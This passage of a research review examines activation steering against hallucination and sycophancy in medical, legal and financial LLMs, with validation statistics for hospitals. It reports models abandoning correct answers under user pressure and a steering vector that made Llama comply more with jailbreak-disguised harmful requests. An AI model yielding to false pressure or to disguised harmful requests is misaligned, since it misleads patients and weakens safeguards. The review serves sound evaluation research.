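Three people with research experience in AI for healthcare compared answers from three of the records without knowing which model had written them. Each made 18 comparisons, and they agreed on the better answer every time. GPT-OSS-20B made the same choices, so it can probably recognise whether a model has given in. However, it gave the maximum confidence rating in 94% of cases, whereas the experts' average rating reached the maximum in only 17%, so its ratings would not help a hospital decide which answers need a second look. These comparisons covered only conversations with false claims or pressure, so nobody checked the ordinary answers by hand.

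What this study counts as "hallucination" limits the result more than the choice of judge does. In the paper's examples, a "hallucination" message says that the record lists Endocrinology and that the model's answer is wrong, while a "sycophancy" message makes the same claim and tells the model to agree. Both test whether the model will abandon an answer that it can read in the prompt and has usually just given correctly, and neither requires recall. Steering is most likely to work on such a task, and success there does not suggest that a similar vector would help with "Should patients take ainovirine with food?" when no document is present.

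Vankadaru and colleagues also fitted directions on medical questions, but these did not beat the controls in any of 16 recall tests. The two studies are compatible if a refitted vector can keep the model to its source but cannot help it find a missing answer. However, Tripathi and colleagues report no random-direction control, no version with steering always on, and no prompt telling the model to trust the record over the user, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the fitted directions and how much from the gate. They also did not test records from another hospital.

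### Resisting a wrong hint in exam questions

The same kind of pressure can affect a model's medical answers. In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) tested MedGemma-27B on 1,273 medical exam questions, once without a hint and once with a false hint that most of its colleagues believed a particular wrong option was correct. With the hint, the model switched from the right answer to the suggested wrong one on 135 questions.

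The paper presents the problem as confabulation, where a model invents medical reasons to justify a user's mistake. Its experiment does not measure these invented reasons, because the prompt allowed only a single-letter answer. A steered model could choose the right letter and still invent a reason for it in a longer reply.

Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz subtracted the activations without the hint from those with it and averaged the differences over all the flipped questions. They then subtracted this average vector from the model's activations as it answered. At the best of 62 layers, this corrected 21.9% of the flipped answers, and the model kept 91.2% of its right answers when there was no hint. Grouping the questions into two clusters, each with its own vector, raised corrections to 29.2% but lowered retention to 73.0%.

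All four percentages are consistent with a set of 137 questions, close to the 135 reported. If that was the size, one vector corrected 30 wrong answers and made 12 correct answers wrong, while two vectors corrected 40 and made 37 wrong. Using two vectors therefore corrected ten more answers but made 25 more wrong. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz acknowledge that a loss of this size is a critical barrier to clinical use.

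Even the single vector would do more harm than good if it were always on. In 1,000 exam questions with the hint, about 106 right answers would flip and the vector would restore 23. In 1,000 right answers without a hint, it would make 88 wrong. The 88 may be too high, because questions that flip under pressure are probably ones on which the model was already unsure. The 23 may also be too high, because the researchers chose the layer and computed the vector on the same questions they used for the test. A gate could prevent much of the damage, but they did not try one.

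The study also found that switching off a few suspicious features corrected no answers. This may be because the features that made up the bias kept changing from layer 26 to layer 35, even though its overall direction stayed much the same. Layers 26 and 27 had a feature overlap of only 33%.

### Medical images

Some of the clearest evidence for field-specific directions comes from models that read X-rays. These models often compare an image with an earlier one that does not exist, writing phrases such as "no interval change", because more than 76% of the reports in a major training collection contain such comparisons. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a vector on 5,000 pairs of reports, one with the comparisons and one without. To keep medical content out of the vector,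 they sorted the findings into classes such as "improved" and "worsened", computed a direction for each class and combined them.

In BiomedGPT, the vector reduced an automatic detector's score for these comparisons from 0.237 to 0.189 and raised a measure of agreement with the correct diagnoses from 0.224 to 0.321. A plain average over all the pairs worked much worse, and in one setting it lowered agreement to 0.172 while hardly reducing the comparisons. Random vectors had no effect. In a second, smaller model, the best vector came from 50 hand-picked pairs that differed by a single word, so choosing pairs carefully can matter more than having many.

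The BiomedGPT vector also worked on X-rays from two other collections without refitting, cutting the detector's score by 31% and 37%. This is better evidence of transfer between hospitals than any of the text studies offer. But the best strength and place of injection differed between collections, so a new hospital would need some of its own cases to tune them. In a third model, LLaVA-Med, the vector changed nothing. The radiology team attributes this to the model's architecture, but LLaVA-Med's reports contained almost none of these comparisons before steering, so there was little to remove.

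Inventing an earlier X-ray is a habit of style, which a vector may be well suited to suppressing. *MEDA*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, addresses medical content more directly. It steers activations towards the signs in an image that are relevant to the question, and adds prompts based on diagnostic principles. It improved factual accuracy by at most 10.2% on one X-ray benchmark, but because the method also uses prompts, this gain cannot be attributed to steering alone.

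### Gates for errors of knowledge

A gate can easily detect a message that contradicts the model, but it has less information for detecting a wrong answer to a plain question. Vankadaru and colleagues report results for Llama-3.1-8B, which got 20.8% of the medical questions wrong. A detector that caught half of the errors was right in 58% of its warnings, while one that caught 90% was right in only 41%.

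On MedQA, Liu's matched vector corrected 32% of wrong answers and made 17% of right answers wrong. The table applies these rates and the figures above to 1,000 medical questions, assuming that the vector's rates are the same for the answers a gate selects.

| | Answers steered | Corrected | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,000 | 67 | 135 | −68 |
| Gate that catches 90% of errors | 452 | 60 | 45 | +15 |
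| Gate that catches 50% of errors | 178 | 33 | 13 | +20 |

The gate makes a harmful vector slightly helpful only by preventing damage, and it cannot correct any additional errors. The assumption of equal rates also favours the gate, because the right answers that a detector flags are likely to be shaky ones that steering breaks more easily. Liu tried a gate and found no reliable gain.

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) describes the same problem and remedy in mathematics. Steering corrected some faulty reasoning but spoiled some correct solutions, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict failure from the activations on the question, before the model begins to answer. The system steers only when the classifier predicts a failure. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

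A gate can also fail by steering almost all the time. *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) tested a gate that turns steering on or off at each token, on a task of identifying logical fallacies. The gate turned steering on for 98% of tokens, and performance fell.

The same study contains one of the few tests of representation editing on legal text. A trained edit meant to improve logical reasoning lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 62.5% on one legal set and raised it from 60.0% to 67.5% on another. Each set seems to have had only 40 test items, which would mean four fewer correct answers on the first and three more on the second. Differences that small could easily be chance, and the task was to judge reasoning, not to avoid inventing cases.

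In finance, researchers have used the detector without the steering. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked models numerical questions about company filings and called an answer confident if eight further samples all agreed. On one of the two benchmarks, FinQA, 15% to 23% of these confident answers were wrong. Checking whether repeated answers agree cannot catch such errors, so Wang proposes using a probe to send suspicious answers to a person. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) instead retrieves supporting documents when features linked to finance are only weakly active in a small Gemma model. That signal shows whether the model is treating the text as financial, not whether its answer is true.

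Any of these gates would probably need refitting for a new field, since the error detectors that Vaddi and Vaddi tested transferred poorly between fields. A general gate, such as the one Cheng and colleagues fitted on TruthfulQA, might therefore turn steering on at the wrong times even if the steering vector were sound.

### A general, specialist or mixed fit

No published study compares all three kinds of fit on the same model and the same specialist questions. The table combines evidence from separate studies, so its entries for likely gain are judgements rather than measurements.

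| Fit | Specialist examples needed | Likely gain | Exposure to shift inside the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Test cases only | Uncertain for facts, possibly large against user pressure | Independent of any one hospital's data, but may miss the field altogether |
| Specialist | About 50 to 200 pairs for each behaviour, plus test cases | Large for keeping to a record, none shown for recall | High |
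| Mixed | The same pairs, plus general ones | Untested for steering | Probably lower than for a specialist fit |

A general vector may be enough when the aim is to resist pressure. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with ready-made vectors for sceptical personas. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, these vectors reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a purpose-built vector did, and the models stayed accurate when the user was correct. A hospital could try such a vector before writing 200 pairs, though nobody has reported testing one on patient records.

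For factual questions, the case for specific directions is stronger, but the effects are tiny. In the steering experiment by Ying and colleagues, most specific directions helped slightly, but the sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. That is a good reason not to leave an anti-sycophancy vector on during ordinary questions. Even the helpful directions made the wrong answer less likely without making the right one more likely. In free text, a model steered this way might give a different wrong answer instead.

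A specialist fit is the most vulnerable to changes in the type of text within its field. Detectors fitted on medical research questions were close to useless on medical exams, and a vector fitted on discharge summaries may do no better on clinic letters or laboratory reports. The fitting pairs should therefore come from several kinds of document, and the test cases from at least one other kind.

Adding general examples should make a fit less dependent on one source, and joint training worked well for probes when the mixture included the target field. But the proportions matter, because if each set contains equal numbers of true and false answers, a difference of means over the combined data is an average of the separate differences, weighted by the size of each set. Suppose the general and specialist differences are equally long and have a cosine of 0.3. With 860 general pairs and 140 specialist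 ones, the combined direction has a cosine of only 0.44 with the specialist direction. Giving the two sets equal weight raises it to 0.81 without requiring more labelled cases. The specialist direction is a noisy estimate from 140 pairs, so the best weight may lie between these two, and a hospital could choose it on the same tuning cases it uses to set the steering strength.

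## Side effects and simpler remedies

A steering vector that corrects more answers than it breaks can still have side effects. It may make the model's writing less fluent, shorten its answers, change which requests it refuses, or make the model depend more on the text in the prompt. These side effects matter most when a hospital or law firm could get the same benefit from a better prompt, a search of reliable documents, several attempts at each answer, or a human check.

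### What else an edit can change

Researchers usually check whether steering affects general ability, using MMLU or school mathematics problems. Moderate steering tends to leave it intact. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and reasoning scores typically changed by less than 2 percentage points.

However, an average score can hide a loss in one kind of task. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge arguments by their logical form. Performance on factual subjects fell sharply, while performance on formal logic often held up better. The models stayed fluent at steering strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6, but their fluency deteriorated from 0.8 upwards.

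The loss of fluency also depends on the model. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted vectors for hallucination and sycophancy from three models. Coherence stayed above 89% except in Llama-3.1-8B with the hallucination vector at the highest strength, where it fell to 40%.

Shorter answers are an easily overlooked side effect of steering. According to *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026), steering makes models that read images end their answers early, and part of the apparent gain in accuracy is a by-product of such changes. If each statement independently has a 5% chance of being false, cutting an answer from ten statements to five lowers the chance that it contains an error from about 40% to 23%, even though each statement is no more reliable. The shorter answer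 may also leave out a warning the patient needs.

Steering against confabulation can also affect opinions and refusals. Siu and colleagues found that it made Gemma-2-2B agree more with left-leaning political statements and Llama-3.1-8B more with right-leaning ones. Across the models, the shifts reached 28% to the left and 25% to the right. A gate generally reduced side effects, but Llama still became more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests when gated steering was used to keep it consistent with its prompt. In Gemma, four of the five steering methods made hallucination worse on average.

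### Following the document, including the wrong one

Retrieval only works if the model uses the retrieved documents, and it may answer from memory instead. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to follow the supplied text. They then checked whether the models kept their general abilities, whether they could still answer from memory without any text, and what happened when the text was distracting.

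One question asks who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship. The original passage names the Arkansas Razorbacks, and an "updated" passage names the Duke Blue Devils instead. A distracting passage says the Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996, which is on the same topic but doesn't answer the question.

Goyal and Daumé fitted vectors on 256 examples, contrasting the updated answer with the old one when the prompt contained the updated passage. To protect the model's memory, they added examples that had the old answer and no passage. They tested five steering methods on four models, with 500 questions for each condition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering with a difference of means. The correct answer is the updated one in the first column of results and the original one in the other two.

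| Model | Updated passage | No passage | Distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

Across all five methods, steering raised scores by 8 to 27 points with the updated passage and lowered them by 10 to 25 with the distracting one. Scores on general tests mostly changed little. The main exception was a vector trained directly on the desired answers, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 27 points and its mathematics score by 17.

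A developer who checked only the updated passages, the questions without passages and MMLU would have approved most of these vectors. The vectors seem to make the model rely more on any supplied text, perhaps because the fitting examples never included a passage that it should ignore. Goyal and Daumé did not test the obvious remedy of adding such passages, and they doubt that tuning on known attacks would protect against new ones.

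The test's scoring required a match with the expected answer, so a cautious reply such as "the passage does not say who won in 1994" would count as wrong, and some of the losses may be harmless. The updated passages are false, since Arkansas did win in 1994. They are a reasonable way to represent a guideline that has changed since the model's training, but a model that follows them more closely would presumably also follow a mistaken patient record.

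The documents that clinicians and lawyers search will contain many distractions. A search for advice on ainovirine might return the leaflet for another HIV drug ending in "-virine" that patients have to take with meals. A lawyer's search might return a decision from another state, or one that a higher court has since overruled. The question can also mislead the model. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that people without a lawyer may state a mistaken legal premise, which the model then accepts and builds on. Steering the model towards the supplied text could make it more likely to accept such a premise.

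Whether steering helps overall depends on the mix of documents. If a share *u* of questions comes with a passage that is right and new, and a share *d* with a distraction, accuracy changes by

gu − ld,

where *g* is the gain on the first kind and *l* the loss on the second. This assumes that steering makes no difference to the remaining questions. For Qwen, *g* is 25 points and *l* is 21, so steering helps if there are at least 84 useful updates for every 100 distractions. Llama-3.2-3B would need 180. In most collections, a good share of the relevant documents will agree with what the model already knows, and these give steering little to improve. A hospital could easily have more distractions than useful updates.

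Goyal and Daumé found a similar weakness when they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with a difference-of-means vector raised compliance with such requests from 84% to 92%, while the safety score on plainly harmful requests fell only from 97% to 93%. But when the harmful requests included text designed to bypass the model's safeguards, the score fell from 55% to 27%. The activations for these disguised requests were close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that encouraged the model to answer harmless requests also encouraged it to answer the disguised ones.

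### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is the natural alternative to a fixed vector because both add little computation to each answer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest early comparison, used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The models had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into an answer to an ordinary instruction. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so failure on any one lowers it sharply.

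Prompting scored 0.894 on average, the best fine-tuning method 0.741, and the best steering method 0.543. That steering method trains a vector to detect and produce the concept together. Steering with a plain difference of means scored 0.239 and steering with the weights of a probe scored 0.098, although both were among the best detectors of the same concepts, with an AUROC of about 0.94. The steering methods had 144 examples per concept and a search over 14 strengths, whereas the language model that wrote the prompt had only the concept's description.

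Supporters of sparse autoencoders have since improved on the method's poor score of 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose the features and came close to one of AxBench's fine-tuning results. That result was only 0.615, so prompting remained well ahead.

SteerEval, a successor with more structured targets, gave similar results. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on personality, sentiment and language style. Each target had three levels of detail, from a general aim such as "show enthusiasm" to an exact requirement such as using the word "hooray". On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored about 3.1 out of 4 overall, the best steering method scored 2.56, and a difference of means scored 1.98. The difference of means scored 2.76 on general aims but 0.07 on exact requirements,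 while prompting stayed at around 3 at every level.

That decline is a bad sign for factual correction, because a dose or a case citation also has to be exact. The comparison is loose, though, since SteerEval's exact targets are arbitrary phrases that nothing in the model's stored knowledge would favour.

Steering methods have begun to catch up with prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found that it changes them a lot at some tokens and barely at others. They trained an edit to imitate this variation. Applied at every layer, the edit beat prompting on the AxBench concepts for one layer of each Gemma model, scoring 0.871 to prompting's 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger. However, the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

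None of these benchmarks measures whether steering makes answers true. Some include hallucination, but as a trait to induce. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points compared with prompting, but this doesn't show that steering can reduce confabulation. The most direct comparison on truthfulness is still on TruthfulQA, where few-shot prompting outperformed inference-time intervention on LLaMA-7B.

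### What the healthcare review's percentages mean

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviews 44 studies published between January 2019 and April 2025. Its summary table, which does not include steering, appears to rank remedies by "reduction in hallucinations": 85–95% for human review, 30–50% for retrieval, 25–45% for knowledge graphs (structured databases of medical relationships), 20–35% for self-checking by the model and 15–25% for specialised training.

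The ranges do not all measure the same thing. The retrieval figure is the fall in factual errors compared with the same kind of model without retrieval. The text describes the self-checking figure as an improvement in factual accuracy. For human review, the table and abstract report a reduction, but the text gives 85–95% as the accuracy of the whole system. The table also lists 20–40% for red teaming, in which experts try to provoke errors, but the abstract describes that figure as an improvement in detecting errors.

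Suppose a model gets 20% of answers wrong. Retrieval that cuts errors by 30–50% leaves 10–14% wrong. Human review leaves 1–3% wrong if it removes 85–95% of errors, but 5–15% wrong if it raises accuracy to 85–95%. In the second case, human review might do no better than retrieval.

Basu and Huynh did not pool the results statistically, because the studies differed too much in design and outcome. The ranges come from separate studies with different models, questions and baselines, and most studies gave only qualitative assessments. Seven of the 44 studies were themselves systematic reviews, so some evidence may be counted twice. Basu and Huynh rated 11 studies as high quality and note that positive results are more likely to be published.

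The review still supports retrieval as a sensible starting point, since 18 of the studies covered it and the reported effects are in the same direction. Basu and Huynh also report that combined remedies generally worked better than single ones. One cited study found 40–60% fewer hallucinations with retrieval plus a check on low-confidence statements.

### Legal research tools that use retrieval

Law has better measurements of finished products. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial tools that search legal databases before answering. To count as accurate, an answer had to be correct and supported by its sources. The last column of the table is the remainder after subtracting the accurate and incomplete answers.

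| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41 | 25 | 34 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19 | 62 | 19 |

Practical Law looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column because it often failed to give a full answer. Among complete answers, about 21% from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with 45% from Westlaw and 50% from Practical Law. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave Westlaw more chances to make a false statement.

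All three tools did better than GPT-4 did without retrieval, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary from the university where the researchers worked. Retrieval therefore reduces legal confabulation but does not eliminate it, even when the tools search a professional database.

These rates describe products from 2024. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in April 2025, and *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) still relies on its figure of over 17%. But beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the researchers seem to have tested older versions. It also reports that in April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool, apparently after August 2025. The case shows that errors still reach the courts, but one case is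 not enough to estimate a rate for the current products.

### Comparing remedies at equal cost

The studies above do not hold cost equal across the remedies, so a fair comparison has to start from what each one uses.

| Remedy | Extra cost per answer | Can it supply a missing fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Almost none | No |
| Gated vector | 3% to 85% more running time in Tripathi and colleagues' two models | No |
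| Instruction or examples in the prompt | A longer prompt | Only if the prompt contains it |
| Retrieval | A search and a longer prompt | Yes, if the source has it |
| Ten answers and a vote | Ten times the writing | No |
| Human review | Minutes of expert time | Yes |

A steering vector and a short instruction take the least compute to run, but the instruction needs neither labelled examples nor access to activations. With ten times the compute, majority voting becomes an alternative, and it raised accuracy on MedQA by 7.4 points when no fixed vector gave a reliable gain. Retrieval takes an intermediate amount of compute and may be the only automatic remedy that can work for rare drugs or recent rulings.

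Sometimes a specialised database can replace the language model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on real patients' medication lists in which established drug databases found 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4 found 80. For one dangerous effect on heart rhythm, the databases flagged 85 interactions and GPT-4 flagged 8. A prompt that asked specifically about this effect raised GPT-4's count only to 19, so a hospital with access to the databases would have little reason to use the model for this task.

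The main work in steering is preparing the labelled cases beforehand. If a pharmacist spends five minutes on each of 500 cases, this takes about 42 hours. In the same time, the pharmacist could review 1,250 answers at two minutes each. If 20% of answers are wrong, the pharmacist could catch about 250 errors by checking answers at random, or about 725 by checking those flagged by a detector that is right in 58% of its warnings, like one of those in the study of medical neurons.

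If the system writes 50,000 answers a year, the vector would need a net gain of 0.5 percentage points to match the random checks and about 1.5 points to match the checks on flagged answers. The vector would keep working in later years without more labelling, unless the model or the questions changed. The detector would need its own labelled cases, so the example somewhat favours review.

It also assumes that reviewers notice every error. Artsi and colleagues cite a trial in which 50 physicians made diagnoses, some with help from a language model. The model scored about 90% on its own, but the physicians who used it were not significantly more accurate than those who did not. The trial tested diagnosis, not the checking of finished answers, but it suggests that a doctor and a model together may not perform as well as the better of the two.

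### Where steering could still help

Speed is the clearest advantage of steering. Artsi and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning and multi-stage systems often use two to four times as many tokens, so a reply that took milliseconds can take 5 to 10 seconds. That is too slow for sorting thousands of messages, and retrieval or generating repeated answers would also add delay. A fixed vector would avoid this delay, but so would a short instruction, so the vector would have to work better than the instruction to justify the labelling it requires.

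A second possible use is where no reliable source is available to search, for instance on a device without a network connection. Steering has a better chance of working when the knowledge is common but the system cannot reach a database than when little has been written on the subject, because then the model probably lacks the fact too.

Steering may be most useful when added to another remedy. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on formatting instructions, such as a required number of sections, using a single-layer edit whose strength varied by token. The table gives the percentage of instructions the models followed and a coherence score out of 100 for their answers.

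| Model | Prompt alone | Steering alone | Both | Coherence, prompt alone → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 62.8 | 89.8 | 84.6 → 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 54.9 | 83.2 | 88.6 → 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 81.5 → 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 66.1 | 93.1 | 94.8 → 94.6 |

Adding steering to the prompt improved format-following by 7 to 24 points over the prompt alone, but reduced coherence slightly in Gemma-2-9B and considerably in Mistral. Following a format is very different from recalling a fact, though, and on TruthfulQA, adding inference-time intervention to few-shot prompting gained only about two points.

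With retrieval, the most promising combination would be to steer the model towards the supplied text only if the text first passes a separate relevance check. If that check were perfect, Qwen would keep its 25-point gain on updated passages and lose nothing on distracting ones. Real checks make mistakes, and Goyal and Daumé did not test one. A hospital that tried this would also need to compare it with simply telling the model to use the passage only if it answers the question.

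## Validating a steered model before high-stakes use

A hospital that still prefers steering after trying a better prompt needs to test the steered model once more, on cases not used to build the vector. Published studies have done only parts of this test. Tripathi and colleagues used patients' records held out from fitting, and Basu and colleagues had three physicians label every triage case, but in both studies software graded nearly all the steered answers. Full validation requires setting the question, the system and the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

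### Intended use and harmful errors

The hospital first writes down what the system is for, for example, "The system drafts answers to hospital pharmacists' questions about adult patients' medicines, and a pharmacist reads each draft before using it." This description excludes children, emergencies and questions from patients, so a good validation result would not support those uses.

The hospital then lists the errors that could hurt someone. Sha and colleagues point out that the usual scores often fail to reflect clinical risk, because false reassurance and omissions can have very unequal consequences for patients. For the pharmacists' tool, harmful errors would include a wrong dose, a missed interaction and advice to take ainovirine with food. A misspelt drug name would not count if any pharmacist would recognise it. A law firm would put an invented decision such as "Himmelstein v. Comcast"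 at the top of its list and a wrong paragraph number much lower. Abstention needs its own category because declining to answer is usually safe but can be harmful when the question is urgent.

### Freezing the system

Next, the hospital freezes everything that affects the answer: the model's exact version, the prompt, the steering direction and strength, the layers or heads being steered, the gate's threshold, the sampling settings and the numerical precision. A difference in any of these can spoil the comparison, as the different sampling settings may have done in the triage study.

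A steering vector is specific to the model it was fitted on. Tripathi and colleagues worked out the heads, directions and strengths separately for each of their two models, and a hospital should expect to do the same when the developer releases a new version. Many hospitals also compress a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save memory. This shifts the activations slightly, so a strength chosen at 16 bits may be too weak or too strong at 4.

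### Choosing the test cases

A random split puts similar cases, often from the same ward and month, in both the fitting and test sets. It therefore measures how the system performs on cases like those it was fitted on. To measure how it performs when conditions change, the hospital has to hold back whole groups of cases, such as all those from one ward or month.

| Hold out by | Example | Weakness it could expose |
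|---|---|---|
| Source | Letters from a clinic that supplied no fitting cases | The vector reflects one hospital's writing style |
| Date | Questions about advice that changed after the model's training | Steering favours the old advice |
| Specialty | All HIV cases, if the fitting cases came from other wards | The vector works only in familiar specialties |
| Term frequency | The tenth of drugs that appear least often in the hospital's records | Gains on common drugs hide damage on rare ones |

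All cases from one patient should stay on the same side of the split between fitting and test data. If the finished system will search documents, the test should also include irrelevant and outdated passages, because steering can make a model use them too readily.

### What to compare it with

Validation should compare the steered model with at least four alternatives on the same cases: the unsteered model, the unsteered model with a good prompt, the model steered with a random direction of the same length, and the model steered with a vector fitted on specialist examples. If the vector under test was itself fitted on specialist examples, the fourth alternative should use a general vector instead. A single random direction could do unusually well or badly by chance, so ten would be better. The prompt and the alternative vector should each be tuned on the same number of cases as the steered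 model.

The most important comparison for a buyer is between steering and a good prompt. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately used a plain prompt, which told the model to be a helpful clinical assistant and rely on the record, so that prompt engineering would not affect their results. That is sensible for research, but a hospital wants to know whether steering beats the best prompt its staff can write. Tripathi and colleagues also report that their steered 4-billion-parameter model resisted pressure about as well as models with more than 100 billion parameters, so a hospital with the hardware for a larger model could test one as a fifth alternative.

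With this many comparisons, one will probably look good by chance. The hospital should name its main comparison in advance, most naturally the comparison of steering with the good prompt, and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

### Expert judges, and a check on the automated one

People who know the field should grade free-text answers. For example, two pharmacists could grade each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and record separately whether it is correct, whether it is complete and whether it is harmful. They should see the answers in random order without knowing which system wrote them. Steering can make answers recognisable, for instance by starting many of them with "The record does not support that", so the graders should also guess which system wrote each answer to test whether the blinding worked.

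Grading five systems' answers to 1,000 cases, at two minutes per answer, takes about 167 person-hours, or twice that if two people grade every answer. An automated judge takes far less human time, but its errors can look like an effect of steering. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It reports 18 + 49 = 67 harmful answers. Now suppose steering leaves the same 20 harmful answers but makes the style more cautious, so the judge wrongly flags only 3% of the harmless ones. The count falls to 47, so the harmful-answer rate appears to drop by two percentage points even though the model is no safer.

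The hospital should therefore compare the judge with the experts separately for steered and unsteered answers. Overall agreement is a poor measure, because a judge that called every answer safe would agree with the experts 98% of the time in this example. The share of harmful answers that the judge catches is more informative, but measuring it precisely takes many harmful answers. If the judge catches 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%. Adding answers with planted errors would narrow the interval, but those errors need to resemble the ones the model makes.

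### Testing corrections against damage

Because both systems answer the same questions, the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test ignores the questions on which steering made no difference and asks whether corrections (*b*) and newly broken answers (*c*) are unequal beyond chance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

In Basu and colleagues' best result, *b* was 19 and *c* was 4, which gives a test statistic of 14²/23, or 8.5, and a p-value of about 0.004. A split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers had computed the vector from the same cases, which the test doesn't account for. Steering broke 6.2% of the correct detections, with a confidence interval from 2.4% to 14.8%, so the true share could be more than twice what they observed.

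McNemar's test can also miss serious disruption. Liu's matched vector on MedQA changed roughly 140 answers from right to wrong and roughly 140 from wrong to right, which gives a χ² near zero. A hospital should publish both counts (*b* and *c*) as well as the p-value, and run the test again on harmful errors alone.

The number of cases needed depends on how many answers change as well as on the net gain. Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain of three percentage points. If steering corrects 5% of all answers and makes another 2% wrong, the hospital needs about 610 cases. If steering corrects 15% and makes another 12% wrong, the gain is the same but the hospital needs about 2,350 cases.

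### Showing that steering is not worse

A non-significant result is not evidence that steering is safe. Suppose that in 1,000 cases steering removes 10 harmful answers and introduces 12. The difference is not significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.83), but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 0.7 percentage points fewer harmful answers to 1.1 points more.

A non-inferiority test handles this properly. Before the trial, the hospital sets the largest increase in harmful answers that it would accept, called the margin, and steering passes only if the whole interval lies below it. With a margin of one point, the system in this example fails. If the same rates held in 2,000 cases, the upper limit would fall to about 0.85 points and it would pass. When there is truly no difference, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

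n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of answers that change) / margin².

If 2.2% of answers change between harmful and harmless, the test needs about 1,700 cases. The margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in harmful answers, is a clinical decision, since one percentage point means 500 extra harmful answers a year in a system that writes 50,000. Someone who sets the margin after seeing the data can make it wide enough for almost any system to pass.

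Equivalence is the stricter claim that two systems differ by less than the margin in either direction. A hospital might want to show that steering and a good prompt are equivalent so that it can choose the cheaper one. Liu's vector changed about 22% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At that rate, showing equivalence within two percentage points takes about 4,700 questions, nearly four times the size of MedQA's test set.

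### When the test finds no harmful answers

If the steered model gives no harmful answers in 300 cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful answers is below about 1%. This is because, if the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no harmful answers would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. The true rate could still be just below 1%, which would mean nearly 500 harmful answers in 50,000.

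If only 20 of the 300 cases concern rare diseases, finding no confabulations among them is still compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Meeting the 1% limit for these patients would take about 300 rare-disease cases. A random sample would need about 4,500 cases to include that many, so the hospital should seek out rare cases and report them separately. These figures also assume that the cases are independent, and twenty questions about one patient provide much less evidence than one question about each of twenty patients.

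### Rules for stopping, refitting and abstaining

One harmful answer in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the harmful rate to about 1.6%. Bringing that limit back below 1% takes 473 cases in total, with no second harmful answer. If the hospital adds the extra cases only after seeing one harmful answer in the first 300, the model gets a second chance to pass. A model with a true harmful rate of 1% would pass this two-stage test 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The hospital can allow for this by writing the second stage into the plan and making both stages slightly larger.

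Other stopping rules are simpler. The hospital could pause the test whenever steering turns a safe answer into one that could kill or permanently injure a patient. It could also drop steering if the good prompt performs as well as steering does.

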